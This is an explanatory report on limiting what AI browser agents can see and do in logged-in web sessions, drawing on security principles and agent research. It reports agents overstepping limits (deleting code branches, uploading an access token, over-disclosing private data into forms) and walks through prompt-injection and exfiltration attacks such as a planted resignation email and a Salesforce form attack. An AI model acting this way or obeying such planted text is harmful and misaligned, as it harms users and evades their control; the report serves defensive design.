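# Least-privilege accounts for AI agents that act in logged-in web sessions

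## What an agent can do in a logged-in web session

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions, such as clicking, typing or calling tools, to carry out a task for a user. Many agents work in a web browser, where they read a page, act on a button or form field, and then read the page that results. This lets them book a flight or sort an inbox on websites that weren't designed for agents. Much of this work requires a login, and the simplest way to provide one is to let the agent use a browser where the user is already logged in. The agent can then usually see and do whatever the user can.

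A logged-in session gives an agent more access than most tasks need. Least privilege, an old principle of computer security, holds that a program or user should have only the authority its task requires. One way to apply it here is to give the agent an account that can view less information and take fewer actions. How much this helps depends on what an ordinary login allows.

### How a login works

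HTTP, the web's basic protocol, is mostly stateless, meaning that by default a server handles each request without connecting it to earlier ones. Cookies let a server link requests, so a shop's website doesn't have to ask for the password at every click. A cookie is a short string that a server sends to a browser and that the browser sends back with later requests to the same site. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), an internet standard for cookies, gives the example of a server that sends a session identifier named SID with the value 31d4d96e407aad42. The browser then returns that string with each request the cookie covers.

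When a user logs in, the server checks the password, generates a random session identifier, stores it with a record of whose session it is, and sends it to the browser as a cookie. The browser attaches the identifier to every later request, and the server uses it to find the session and return that user's orders or messages. The password isn't needed again until the session ends. Barth suggests two weeks as a reasonable lifetime for a typical session identifier.

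Passwords and session cookies are both credentials, meaning they prove identity or authority to a system. A password is something only the user should know. A session cookie shows that a request comes from a browser in which somebody logged in earlier, but not who is using the browser now. According to *Session Management*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a session runs between a site and the software a person uses, and it continues because that software has a secret that the site issued at login. During a logged-in session, the website treats requests from the browser as coming from a particular user, so anything that controls the browser can act as that user.

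### Why the agent's click looks like the user's

An agentic browser (one with an AI agent built in) is mostly an ordinary browser. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical blog post about a lawsuit over such a browser, describes its parts. The browser engine communicates with websites and displays their pages. The harness is a program that passes the page's contents to an AI model and carries out the model's instructions. The model usually runs on the vendor's servers. When the model returns an instruction to press a button, the harness passes it to the engine, which sends the site the same request that the user's mouse click would have produced, with the user's cookie attached.

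The model doesn't need to see the cookie for this to work, just as a person shopping online never sees it. The agent's access depends only on whether it shares the browser's passwords, cookies and stored data. An agent that shares all of them is "basically the user", as the blog puts it, while the site can't distinguish an agent that shares none of them from a stranger's computer.

A site can't use the user-agent string, the line of text a browser sends to identify itself, to tell Comet, the agentic browser from the AI company Perplexity, from Google Chrome, because both send the same string. Using Chrome's string isn't necessarily deceptive, since sites sometimes switch off features for browsers they don't recognise. Educated Guesswork points out that Vivaldi, a browser built on the same open-source code as Chrome, mostly uses Chrome's string too.

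Amazon wanted agents in its store to identify themselves, and it sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian computer-access laws. Comet's assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back directions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. On 4 August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit concluded that, on the record before it, the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers. The judges attributed the agent's requests to the user for much the same reason a web server does, which is that they came from the user's browser. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that this is a narrow holding about the word "access" and leaves Amazon free to set rules for agents in its terms of service. The court left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again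 Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Agents don't behave exactly like people on a page, and a site can measure the difference. *FP-Agent* (2026) presents a detection system that uses these behavioural fingerprints, and the system recognised all seven browsing agents in its case study. The bot detection of Cloudflare, a company that screens traffic for websites, recognised only one, so a site that relies on a standard commercial product may well miss the agent. Even if the site detects the agent, the cookie is still valid, and unless the site has a separate rule for agents, it will go on serving the owner's data to whatever presents that cookie.

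Sites can also ask users to authenticate again during a session. NIST requires this periodically, to confirm that the person hasn't walked away from an open session, and it allows sites to monitor sessions for signs of fraud. Asking for the password before a sensitive change would stop an agent that doesn't have it. An inactivity timeout is a weaker check on agents, because an agent working through a list of tasks keeps resetting it.

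### One browser, many accounts

People are usually logged in to several sites at once. Barth says general-purpose browsers should be able to store at least 3,000 cookies. Most of these have nothing to do with logins (a cookie may just record a preferred language), but a browser in daily use can easily hold open sessions for email, a bank, a few shops and an employer's files. Each session starts and ends independently, so logging out of the bank leaves the email session open. A user who gives an agent the browser for a task on one site also gives it access to every other open session.

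Browsers normally stop a page from one site from reading a page from another, so it is reasonably safe to have a bank open in one tab and a dubious forum in the next. An agent can get around this separation without breaking it, because its job is to read in one tab and act in another. Educated Guesswork recounts a demonstration by Brave, another browser company, against Comet. The user asked for a summary of a Reddit page. Text on that page redirected the agent, and the attacker took over the user's Perplexity account and extracted email from the user's Gmail.

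An agent in a logged-in web session can use the account to act as well as to read private data. Members of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web, discussed such agents in November 2025. W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), the draft minutes of that discussion, records that one participant objected to describing the danger as one of privacy, because the agent gets access to capabilities and reading private data is only one of them. Another agreed, and added that an attacker who can get the agent to change a setting doesn't need to see any data. In this report, an account's visibility is the data it can read, and its permissions are what it can change, send, spend or delete.

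Anything that acts through a logged-in browser, including an agent, can use the account's access, because the browser attaches session cookies to requests automatically, without anyone approving each one. Security engineers call this ambient authority.

### Four ways it goes wrong

This matters mainly when the agent does something the user doesn't want. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about its coding agent, gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

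The agent may be overeager. It understands the goal but goes further in pursuing it than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find. Anthropic keeps a log of such incidents. In one, an agent deleted branches of code on a remote server after misinterpreting an instruction. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token for GitHub, a site that hosts code, to an internal computing cluster. Such cases are hard to catch because each step looks like sensible problem-solving.

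The agent may misjudge what its action will affect, for example by treating a resource that other people depend on as a test copy. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been a colleague's.

Someone may have planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads (prompt injection), or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that, at the time of its post, it was not seeing misalignment as a cause in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment.

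Anthropic tuned its own defence to overeagerness and honest mistakes because those were the failures its internal testing found. But prompt injection deserves more weight for a browser agent, which spends its time on pages and messages that other people wrote, than for a coding agent, which spends much of its time in its user's own files.

The attack works because a language model receives everything as one stream of text. Educated Guesswork gives a toy example in which an employer pastes a CV into a chatbot below the instruction "Rate this candidate", and the CV opens with "very highly, like 10/10". The model reads the two as one request and gives the candidate ten out of ten. Real systems put markers between the instruction and the document, but these do not separate them reliably, and attackers can hide their text where no human reader will notice it.

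OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a more alarming example, which the company found by attacking Atlas, its own browser with an agent mode. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker, so that the model learned from its successes and failures. The attacker could write a malicious text, run it in a simulator to see how the Atlas agent would respond, read the agent's reasoning, and revise the text several times before finalizing it.

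One of its attacks began with an email in the user's inbox containing instructions to send a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent came across the email, took the instructions as genuine, and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

The agent could already send anything to anyone from the mailbox, so the email did not have to defeat a password or exploit a bug in the mail service. The task required much less access. OpenAI responded with a newly trained version of the agent and stronger safeguards around it, but also wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". It advised users to keep the agent logged out when the task allows, or to limit it to specific sites. A participant in the W3C discussion had similarly proposed that the user grant access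 to, say, Gmail at the start of a task and that the agent be logged out of everything else.

This is sound advice, and it would have contained Brave's attack, which started on Reddit and ended in Gmail. It would not have stopped the resignation letter, because someone who wants help with email has to let the agent into the mailbox, and an ordinary login lets the agent do everything the user can do there.

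### Two safeguards, and a shop

A restricted account is an account or session that a user gives to an agent, in which the agent can see less than the user can, do less, or both. Its limits hold whatever the agent attempts, including when it makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions.

An action classifier is a model that reviews each action the agent proposes and allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user for approval. Unlike a fixed limit, it can take the user's request into account, but it can also misjudge an action.

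In a hypothetical case, the owner of an online shop wants an agent to answer customer messages in the shop's admin site, where each message opens a ticket. She could let the agent use the browser where she is already logged in, or set up a restricted account for it.

| | Owner's account | Restricted account |
|---|---|---|
| Customer data it can see | 40,000 customer records | The 60 open tickets |
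| Replies to customers | Yes | Yes |
| Refunds | Up to $20,000 in bulk | At most $500 a day |
| Bank account that receives the shop's payouts | Can change it | Cannot change it |

Anyone can write to a shop, so strangers supply most of what this agent reads. Suppose a ticket begins as a complaint about a late parcel, then tells the agent to refund every order from last month and send future payouts to a new bank account. If the agent obeys while using the owner's session, the site receives properly authenticated requests from the owner's browser. The agent can refund $20,000 and redirect the shop's income before she notices. In the restricted account, the change of bank details fails and refunds stop at $500 for the day. The same refund limit applies if there is no attacker and the agent starts refunding every customer who sounds annoyed.

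A classifier should catch the bulk refund and the new bank account in either case, since the owner asked only for replies to messages. A single $400 refund to a customer with a plausible complaint is harder to classify. Both accounts permit it, so the classifier has to judge whether the owner would have wanted it.

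## The security principles behind least privilege

The idea of giving a program less authority than its user has is much older than AI agents. In 1975, when many people often shared one computer, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for keeping users out of one another's data in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They drew the principles from experience because nobody had a complete method for building a large system without security flaws, and test break-ins kept succeeding. Lecturers still teach from the list. For example, Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, included a scan of it in the slides for a university security course. Four of the eight principles bear directly on an agent's account.

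### Four principles from 1975

In its original wording, least privilege means working with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder argued for it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, so it applies to an agent that cancels the wrong person's job as much as to one that obeys a planted instruction. They added that it leaves fewer programs to investigate after misuse. For example, if a shop's payouts start going to a strange bank account, the owner can rule out an agent whose account can't change bank details.

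In the earlier example, the shop owner's agent answers customer messages, so least privilege means giving it an account that can read open tickets and send replies. The $500 daily refund allowance needs its own justification. If she approves all refunds herself, the agent shouldn't have it.

She could set up such an account by copying her own and switching off whatever looks dangerous, or by starting with an empty account and switching on what the agent needs. The principle of fail-safe defaults, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to E. Glaser in 1965, favours the empty account because it gives no access by default and requires a reason for each permission. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If she leaves out a permission the agent needs, it fails at its task and she soon finds out, whereas she may not discover an unnecessary permission until somebody has used it. A copied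 account may also gain permissions when the shop's software is updated. If an update adds gift cards, for example, the agent may be able to issue them before she has heard of the feature.

Complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object. On a website, the server has to check each request. Hiding the "Change bank details" button from the agent is useless if the server still accepts the request that the button would have sent. According to Saltzer and Schroeder, the principle also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. A shared session can't provide this because the agent's clicks and the owner's reach the site with the same cookie, which is a strong reason to give the agent its own account. Saltzer and Schroeder also say designers should be suspicious of any shortcut that remembers the result of an earlier check, because the user's authority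 may have changed since. If the owner lowers the agent's refund limit at noon, the new limit has to apply to a session that the agent opened at nine.

Separation of privilege means a sensitive action needs two keys, as a bank's safe-deposit box does. If different people or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the box. A shop could apply this by asking for a code from the owner's phone before it changes her bank details. A code sent by email is much weaker if the agent's browser is also logged in to her email, because the agent then has both keys.

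### The confused deputy

A program can stay within its permissions and still do harm on someone else's behalf. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) illustrates this with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code people write into code a machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which features of the programming language people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory, including the company's billing file, BILL.

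One customer learned the name of the billing file and typed it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, which covered SYSX, and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing information, which the customer had no authority to touch.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler can't refuse to write to every file in another directory, because customers have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse to write to everything in SYSX, because some people have legitimate access to it. If it refused to write only to BILL, the other sensitive files would still be exposed, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until Tymshare granted the licence,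 and spotting the problem in advance would have meant examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, and could not specify which one to use for a given request. Security engineers now call any program a "confused deputy" if someone tricks it into using its own authority on their behalf. An agent that reads a hostile ticket in the shop owner's session is in much the same position.

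| At Tymshare | In the shop |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The agent |
| The licence to write anywhere in SYSX | The owner's logged-in session |
| Recording statistics, the purpose of the licence | Answering messages, the purpose of the login |
| A customer who can run the compiler | A stranger who can open a ticket |
| The name BILL, typed as a destination | "Send payouts to this account", written in a ticket |
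| The operating system checks the compiler's licence | The website checks the session cookie |
| Lost billing information | Redirected income |

The agent's situation only partly matches that of Hardy's compiler. Hardy's customer typed a file name where the compiler required one. The agent goes wrong by treating part of the stranger's ticket as an instruction, when the ticket should only be a message to answer. An attacker therefore has far more ways to confuse the agent than the customer had to confuse the compiler.

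The licence was much wider than the job required. Under least privilege, it would have covered only STAT, and the billing information would have survived. But a customer could still have destroyed the statistics by typing STAT as the destination, and Hardy points out that any repair must protect this file too. A restricted account has the same weakness. It keeps the bank details out of the stranger's reach, but the stranger can still misuse what the agent needs for its job, such as the ability to send messages in the shop's name.

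### Ambient authority and capabilities

Tymshare fixed this by adding a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" and specify whether it was acting on the licence or on the customer's authority. A request to open BILL on the customer's authority would then fail. But some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and things other than files needed protection too. Hardy saw it as a sign of poor design that one mechanism told the compiler which file to write to and another authorised the write.

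Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, trace such problems to ambient authority, which they define as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. When a Unix program tries to open a file, for instance, it doesn't choose a credential to present, and the request either succeeds or fails. Likewise, an agent that presses a button doesn't choose between the owner's authority to answer messages and her authority to move money, because one session cookie covers both.

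The alternative is a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves the holder's right to the object named on it. In a capability system, a program refers to a file by presenting the ticket, which both identifies the file and authorises its use. Hardy's compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would pass it another for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for BILL could not send the debugging output there by typing the file's name.

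Websites mostly work more like an access control list, which records who may use each object, than like a capability system. Miller and colleagues reject the idea that the two are equivalent, which they call the Equivalence Myth. The two can look equivalent because, in a table with users down the side and files across the top, an access control list is a column and a user's set of capabilities is a row. One of their objections matters a good deal for agents. Access control lists have to name users in advance, so in practice they name accounts, and every program that runs under an account gets the same access. Capability systems can give each running program its own set of capabilities, which Miller and colleagues consider necessary but not sufficient for least privilege.

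They acknowledge that administrators sometimes create accounts for particular programs, but point out that such an account doesn't distinguish one run of the program from the next. The shop's restricted account is a compromise of this kind. It separates the agent from the owner, but gives the agent the same access whether it is answering a question about opening hours or handling a $400 complaint.

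Capabilities also let people lend access and take it back. Suppose Alice wants to let Bob use a resource for a while. She keeps her own capability and gives him one for a forwarder, a small program that passes his requests to the resource until she switches it off. When she does, Bob's capability stops giving access, both to him and to anyone he has passed it to. A shop owner might want an agent's access to work the same way for each ticket, ending when the ticket closes even if the agent has passed it on. Some web tokens approximate this.

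### A deputy that is always confusable

Capabilities solve Tymshare's problem because a programmer decides in advance which capability the compiler will use for each job. A language model makes that choice while it works, after reading all its input, including the hostile ticket. If it holds separate capabilities for replies and refunds, a persuasive ticket may get it to use the refund capability.

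In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and a database runs part of it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model takes in instructions and outside text as one stream, so programmers have no such separation to enforce. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

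Better training and clearer markers can make an attack harder, but David C still advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, and to limit that damage with safeguards that don't depend on a language model. If the remaining risk is intolerable, a language model may not be right for the job.

The post also describes an "attractively simple approach" from a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges drop to a party's level while it processes information from that party. Nobody would give a random stranger access to privileged tools, so a model shouldn't have access to those tools while it reads strangers' emails.

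Taken literally, this is much stricter than the shop's restricted account. While reading a ticket, the agent could do only what the customer who wrote it can do, such as look up the customer's own orders and ask for a refund. It couldn't grant a refund, even for $5, or open the other 59 tickets. The writer of a malicious ticket would gain nothing from the agent, but it also couldn't do its job, because a customer has no authority to send replies in the shop's name. The owner would have to allow replies as an exception, and a stranger could still exploit that exception to control what the shop says.

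It is also unclear when the agent should get its privileges back. A ticket can remain in the model's context, the text it takes into account, after the agent has finished with it, so the ticket may still affect the agent's later actions.

David C recommends logging failed tool calls as well, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an attack right. This is a small argument for restricted accounts, because they produce failures to log, while in the owner's session the first attempt to change the bank details might succeed.

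### When nobody can list what the task needs

Least privilege assumes that somebody knows what the job requires. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, argue that this assumption does not hold for agents. An Android app generally does a fixed set of things. Its developer picks permissions from a list, the user sees them at installation, and an analyst can examine the code to check that the app needs them. An agent has "no fixed program to analyze", because the model in effect writes a new program each time from a request in ordinary language.

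Their example is a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, to say that the work is done. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but not access anything else in GitLab or the browser session. Nobody could have written this policy before the request arrived. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs a different policy. The secure option is to erase the agent's context and work out the permissions again, but the agent then loses what it has learned. If it keeps the context, something has to choose new permissions while the context still contains text written by strangers.

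A task can also grow legitimately as the agent reads. If issue 745 depends on another issue, a sensible summary would cover both. Here a stranger's text widens the task in a way the user would welcome, but an attacker can write text that looks much the same. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish the two cases by the text's source and how much it changes the task, but they admit that agents have trouble establishing an instruction's source.

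How serious this is depends on the agent's job. The shop's agent is fairly similar to an Android app because it handles its varied tickets with the same few actions, which the owner can list. A general assistant is much harder to restrict with a fixed account because the account has to cover every task the user might bring, so its permissions grow until they are nearly the user's own. Deriving permissions from each request avoids this growth, but only if the derivation is reliable.

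Christodorescu and colleagues also find complete mediation difficult to apply. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and security rules about those make little sense because a click can open a help page or empty an account. The researchers doubt that a language model can do the checking either. If a monitor refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% it allows. A restricted account largely avoids both problems when the website enforces the restrictions. Whatever clicks the agent used, the server receives a specific request, such as one to change bank details, and applies the same rule every time.

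Even so, least privilege does not cover every attack. Christodorescu and colleagues analyse eleven real attacks on agentic systems and classify fewer than half as violations of least privilege. They attribute one of the others, a prompt injection against OpenAI's browser agent ChatGPT Operator, to insecure information flow and to the human as a weak link.

### Least autonomy

Reviewers usually check permissions one account at a time. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that this can miss dangerous arrangements. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access to it. An agent may also use permissions it doesn't have by influencing other agents that have them.

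The theory begins with a measure of how far apart two permissions are. An organisation arranges its resources in a tree, with divisions as branches and individual files or systems as leaves. For two different resources, D is the depth of the smallest branch that contains both, counting the root as 0. The distance between them, which Parisel calls the blast radius, is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. Two resources that share only the root are the farthest apart, and each further level they share divides the distance by four. In Parisel's worked example, one agent can write audit evidence in the Operations division and read legal holds in the Corporate division. The two share only the root and F is 1.75, so the distance is 1.75 × ½ = 0.875.

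The next step is influence. One agent can influence another if they can exchange messages, or if it can write to something the other reads, provided that the permissions involved span at least a threshold distance, θ. An agent's effective autonomy is its own permissions plus those of every agent it can reach through a chain of such links. A system then satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

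- No agent's effective autonomy includes two permissions farther apart than a set budget, τ.
- The organisation has explicitly authorised every influence link.
- No agents can combine in ways the theory prohibits, for example by one agent influencing another that approves its access.

Only the budget matters for an agent that works alone. In the worked example, the budget τ is 0.5, so the agent with the audit evidence and the legal holds exceeds it at 0.875, even though it has no contact with any other agent. Least privilege would allow both permissions if the job needed them, but least autonomy treats the combination itself as a problem, so the organisation has to split the job or justify a larger budget.

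The measure is too crude for designing a single account. It depends on where a resource sits and how sensitive it is, but not on what the agent does to it. Two actions on the same resource are at distance zero, so the measure can't distinguish viewing the shop's bank details from changing them. The organisation also chooses F, θ and τ itself. Parisel presents the theory as a complement to ordinary access control, and it is more useful in that role, especially with several agents.

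Suppose the shop's support agent can't issue refunds but can write notes on an order, and a payments agent reads those notes before it pays. A stranger's ticket could lead the support agent to write a note that causes the payments agent to send money. Each account might pass a least-privilege review, but the damage the support agent can do now includes refunds issued by the payments agent. The payments agent is a poor check on the support agent if it bases its decisions on those notes, though the owner may think of it as the holder of a second key.

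## Restricting what the account can see

An agent can't leak data it never received, even if an attacker completely fools the model. Limiting what an account can see is therefore one of the few protections that don't depend on the model behaving well. But it protects only data the account has no way to read, which may be less than the person who set up the account thinks.

### The path of a leak

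In a typical leak, an agent reads private data, encounters a hostile instruction and sends the data to someone who shouldn't have it. Often the agent encounters the instruction first and follows it in choosing what to read.

*30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* (2026), a page of posts by the programmer Simon Willison, includes a good example. Salesforce, which makes software for managing customers, lets businesses collect potential customers' details through a web form. Sasi Levi and the company Noma Security showed that an attacker could fill in the form with instructions for Salesforce's AI agent. When an employee later asked the agent about that entry, it gathered other potential customers' email addresses and ended its answer with an image whose web address contained them. The employee's browser requested the image, which sent the email addresses to the researchers' server. Salesforce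 allowed images only from approved sites, but the domain of one approved site had expired and the researchers had registered it.

Salesforce blocked the last step of this attack path by correcting the list and stopping the agent from producing links to untrusted sites. Restricting what the agent could see would have helped at an earlier step. If the agent could have read only the entry the employee asked about, it would have had little to send except what the attacker had typed into the form.

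The shop's restricted account protects most of the shop's data in the same way. If a ticket tells the agent to reply with the addresses of everyone who bought a certain watch, the agent can look them up in the owner's session but not in the restricted account. The agent can still reveal anything in the 60 open tickets from the restricted account.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025) warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, because an attacker can use the three together to steal the data. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. Some tools, such as email, provide all three.

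Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this warning. Its design rule is meant to apply until researchers can make agents reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent may have at most two of three properties in a session. If the task needs all three, a person or another reliable check must supervise the agent.

| | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Exposure to untrusted content | Processing of untrustworthy input |
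| Access | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
| Output | A way to send data out | A way to send data out or change anything |
| Forbidden combination | All three | All three in one session without supervision |
| Harm addressed | Data theft | Data theft and harmful actions |

Meta illustrates the rule with a hypothetical Email-Bot that receives a spam message containing instructions to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. If the bot reads only mail from trusted senders, the spam never reaches it. If it runs in a test environment without real data, there is no private data to steal. If it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft, it can't send the data to the attacker. An agent can also switch between these arrangements during a session. For example, it can browse the web without access to private data, then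 permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems.

Willison liked the rule because it covers harmful changes as well as theft. But in *Prompt injection* (2025), a series of posts, he objected to Meta's original diagram, which labelled each pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads strangers' text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that an agent without sensitive access is one that can't affect any system that matters, such as an agent in an isolated test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's definition answers the objection, but under it an agent in a logged-in account will rarely lack sensitive access.

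The shop's restricted account fails both tests. Strangers write the tickets, the tickets contain private data, and the agent sends replies. Reducing the agent's view from 40,000 records to 60 tickets doesn't change either result, because both tests depend on whether an agent has private data, regardless of how much. Under Meta's rule, the owner should still approve each reply.

She could get closer to removing private data by giving the agent one ticket per session, with a fresh context and only that customer's orders. A customer who wrote a hostile ticket could then obtain only their own data. This applies the earlier idea of lowering the agent's privileges to the level of the person it is reading, but only to what the agent can see, so it can still reply. This protection fails if someone writes in under another customer's name.

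Willison generally considers the outbound channel the easiest part of the trifecta to remove. He approved of OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which limits ChatGPT's outgoing network requests without relying on a model to judge them. The shop's agent needs an outbound channel because its job is to send replies. If an agent doesn't need one, engineers may still fail to block every route out.

Anthropic had restricted the web addresses that its Claude chatbot could open, to stop attackers from making it put private data into an address. But Claude could still follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and instructions for Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer before Anthropic removed Claude's ability to follow such links.

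An ordinary click can also reveal private information. *AgentTell* (2026) presents experiments in which the option an agent chose on a page revealed private facts it had read earlier, despite explicit privacy instructions. For example, an agent that has read that its user is pregnant might click on the maternity range when asked to find a coat. The experiments used simple, synthetic websites, so it isn't clear how often this would happen on real ones. But if the agent hasn't read the data, nobody has to find and close every channel through which it could reveal that data.

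### Unintended reading

An agent answering a ticket may receive everything on the page, including the parts a person would mostly ignore. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, a guide to the company's browser extension, explains that Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, and that anything visible in them becomes part of the conversation. On a shop's admin site, the screenshots could include a list of recent orders, a private staff note or a notification with another customer's name.

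This happens without an attack, and the data can remain after the task ends. The extension saves side-panel sessions to the user's history, and the user can reopen them on other devices. When Claude works without asking for approval, the automated check on its actions can also receive the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy. Anthropic advises against using the extension on sites with other people's personal information, which would rule out the admin site of almost any shop. It also suggests using a separate browser profile without sensitive accounts, but that doesn't hide anything on a site the agent has to use.

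Agents that read pages as text have a similar problem, because many send a model on a remote server the whole accessibility tree, a structured description of the screen designed for tools such as screen readers. In *MINIM*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that helps answer an email while an unrelated notification shows a verification code. Their filter runs on the user's device and scores each element separately for sensitivity and for how much the task needs it. It deletes what the task doesn't need, replaces sensitive but necessary values with placeholders, and passes on the rest.

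In 662 test cases, the filter reduced the exposure of irrelevant sensitive data to about 10% of its original level and kept about 95% of the elements the task needed. Stricter settings hid more but soon removed much of what the agent needed. The 95% figure measures how many useful elements survived, not how often an agent would finish the task. Yu and colleagues don't address prompt injection, because they designed the filter to protect against a remote server that collects more than it should.

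A filter like this has to predict what is relevant on every page, and it will sometimes be wrong. A restricted account works earlier, by limiting what the shop's server sends to the agent's browser. If the server never sends a customer's record, no screenshot or accessibility tree can contain it.

### Telling an agent not to look

In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent can reach more data than its user has authorised it to use. Without using prompt injection, they gave agents tasks such as returning a purchase, along with a short document of the details the user was willing to share. The website then requested one detail that wasn't in the document but was somewhere else the agent could look, such as the user's account pages. The form also had optional fields, with text suggesting that extra information would be helpful.

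When a detail was missing, the agents often searched the other sources, came across unrelated private data and entered some of it in the optional fields, which a person might have left blank. The data they entered included details about other people, such as travelling companions. Across three agent programs, disclosure scores averaged about 37% in the runs that completed the task, where 100% means disclosing all the sensitive data the researchers tracked. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the score for the user's own data in the return task was 58.1% when the detail was missing and 0% when the document included it.

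Cheong and colleagues then told the agents which sources they could open and which fields they could fill in. The share of runs that completed the task with no unauthorised disclosure rose from 10.3% to 23.3%, but only about 30% of runs completed it at all. In a task involving medical forms, the instructions stopped all unauthorised disclosure, but the agents still opened sensitive records. This put the records in the model's context, where a hostile instruction on a later page could have led the agent to misuse them.

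The researchers had more success with a second model that checked each form just before submission and cleared unauthorised optional fields. This removed over 96% of the unauthorised disclosure without reducing task success. However, the agent could still read private data, and the second model couldn't remove private data that the agent had put in a required field.

Cheong and colleagues conclude that least privilege isn't sufficient, but their experiments show this only for least privilege by instruction, where the agent can still open everything. If a server had refused to show the order history, the agent would have had to leave the field blank, ask the user or make something up.

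### Sixty tickets out of 40,000 records

If each of the 60 open tickets comes from a different customer, the restricted account lets the agent see data on 60 of the shop's 40,000 customers, or 0.15%. An attacker who gets the agent to send everything it can read obtains data on 60 people instead of 40,000. That is a large improvement, but the percentage can make the account seem safer than it is.

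The set of open tickets changes over time. Suppose each ticket stays open for two days on average, so that about 30 close and 30 new ones arrive every day. Over a year the agent can read about 11,000 tickets, which is more than a quarter of the customer base if they all come from different customers. The 0.15% figure describes a theft at a single moment. The yearly figure is more relevant if a hostile instruction stays in the agent's memory for months, or if somebody gets into a saved history that still contains screenshots of closed tickets.

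The count also has to include everything the account can retrieve, even if it is not on the screen. If the reply page has a search box that finds any customer, the agent can go through all 40,000 records a few at a time, and an export button might let it download them in one file. The agents in Cheong and colleagues' experiments searched for missing details without an attacker telling them to. The owner can check for this access by logging in to the restricted account and searching for a customer who has no open ticket.

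Open tickets may also be the most sensitive data the shop has. An old customer record might contain just a name and an email address, while a ticket can include a current home address or a medical reason for returning a product. If one open ticket is as sensitive as 20 ordinary records, the 60 tickets count as 1,200 records. Added to the other 39,940, they make up about 2.9% of the weighted total, almost twenty times the original figure. The weight of 20 is arbitrary, and any average would understate the risk to a customer who moved house to escape someone and has just written in with her new address.

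### What the agent loses

The agent has to read a ticket to answer it, so any restriction that lets it do the job leaves the ticket's contents exposed. As with permissions, it can also be hard to tell from a request what other data the job requires. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this the "semantic boundary problem". For example, "Answer this customer" might require only the latest message or everything the customer has written since 2019.

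An agent that sees too little can make worse decisions. Suppose a customer writes that a parcel never arrived and asks for $80 back, but staff refunded the order last week and closed the earlier ticket. The owner would see the refund in the order history, but an agent limited to open tickets sees only a plausible complaint and may pay again. This customer may have made an honest mistake, but a dishonest customer who notices the gap can exploit it repeatedly.

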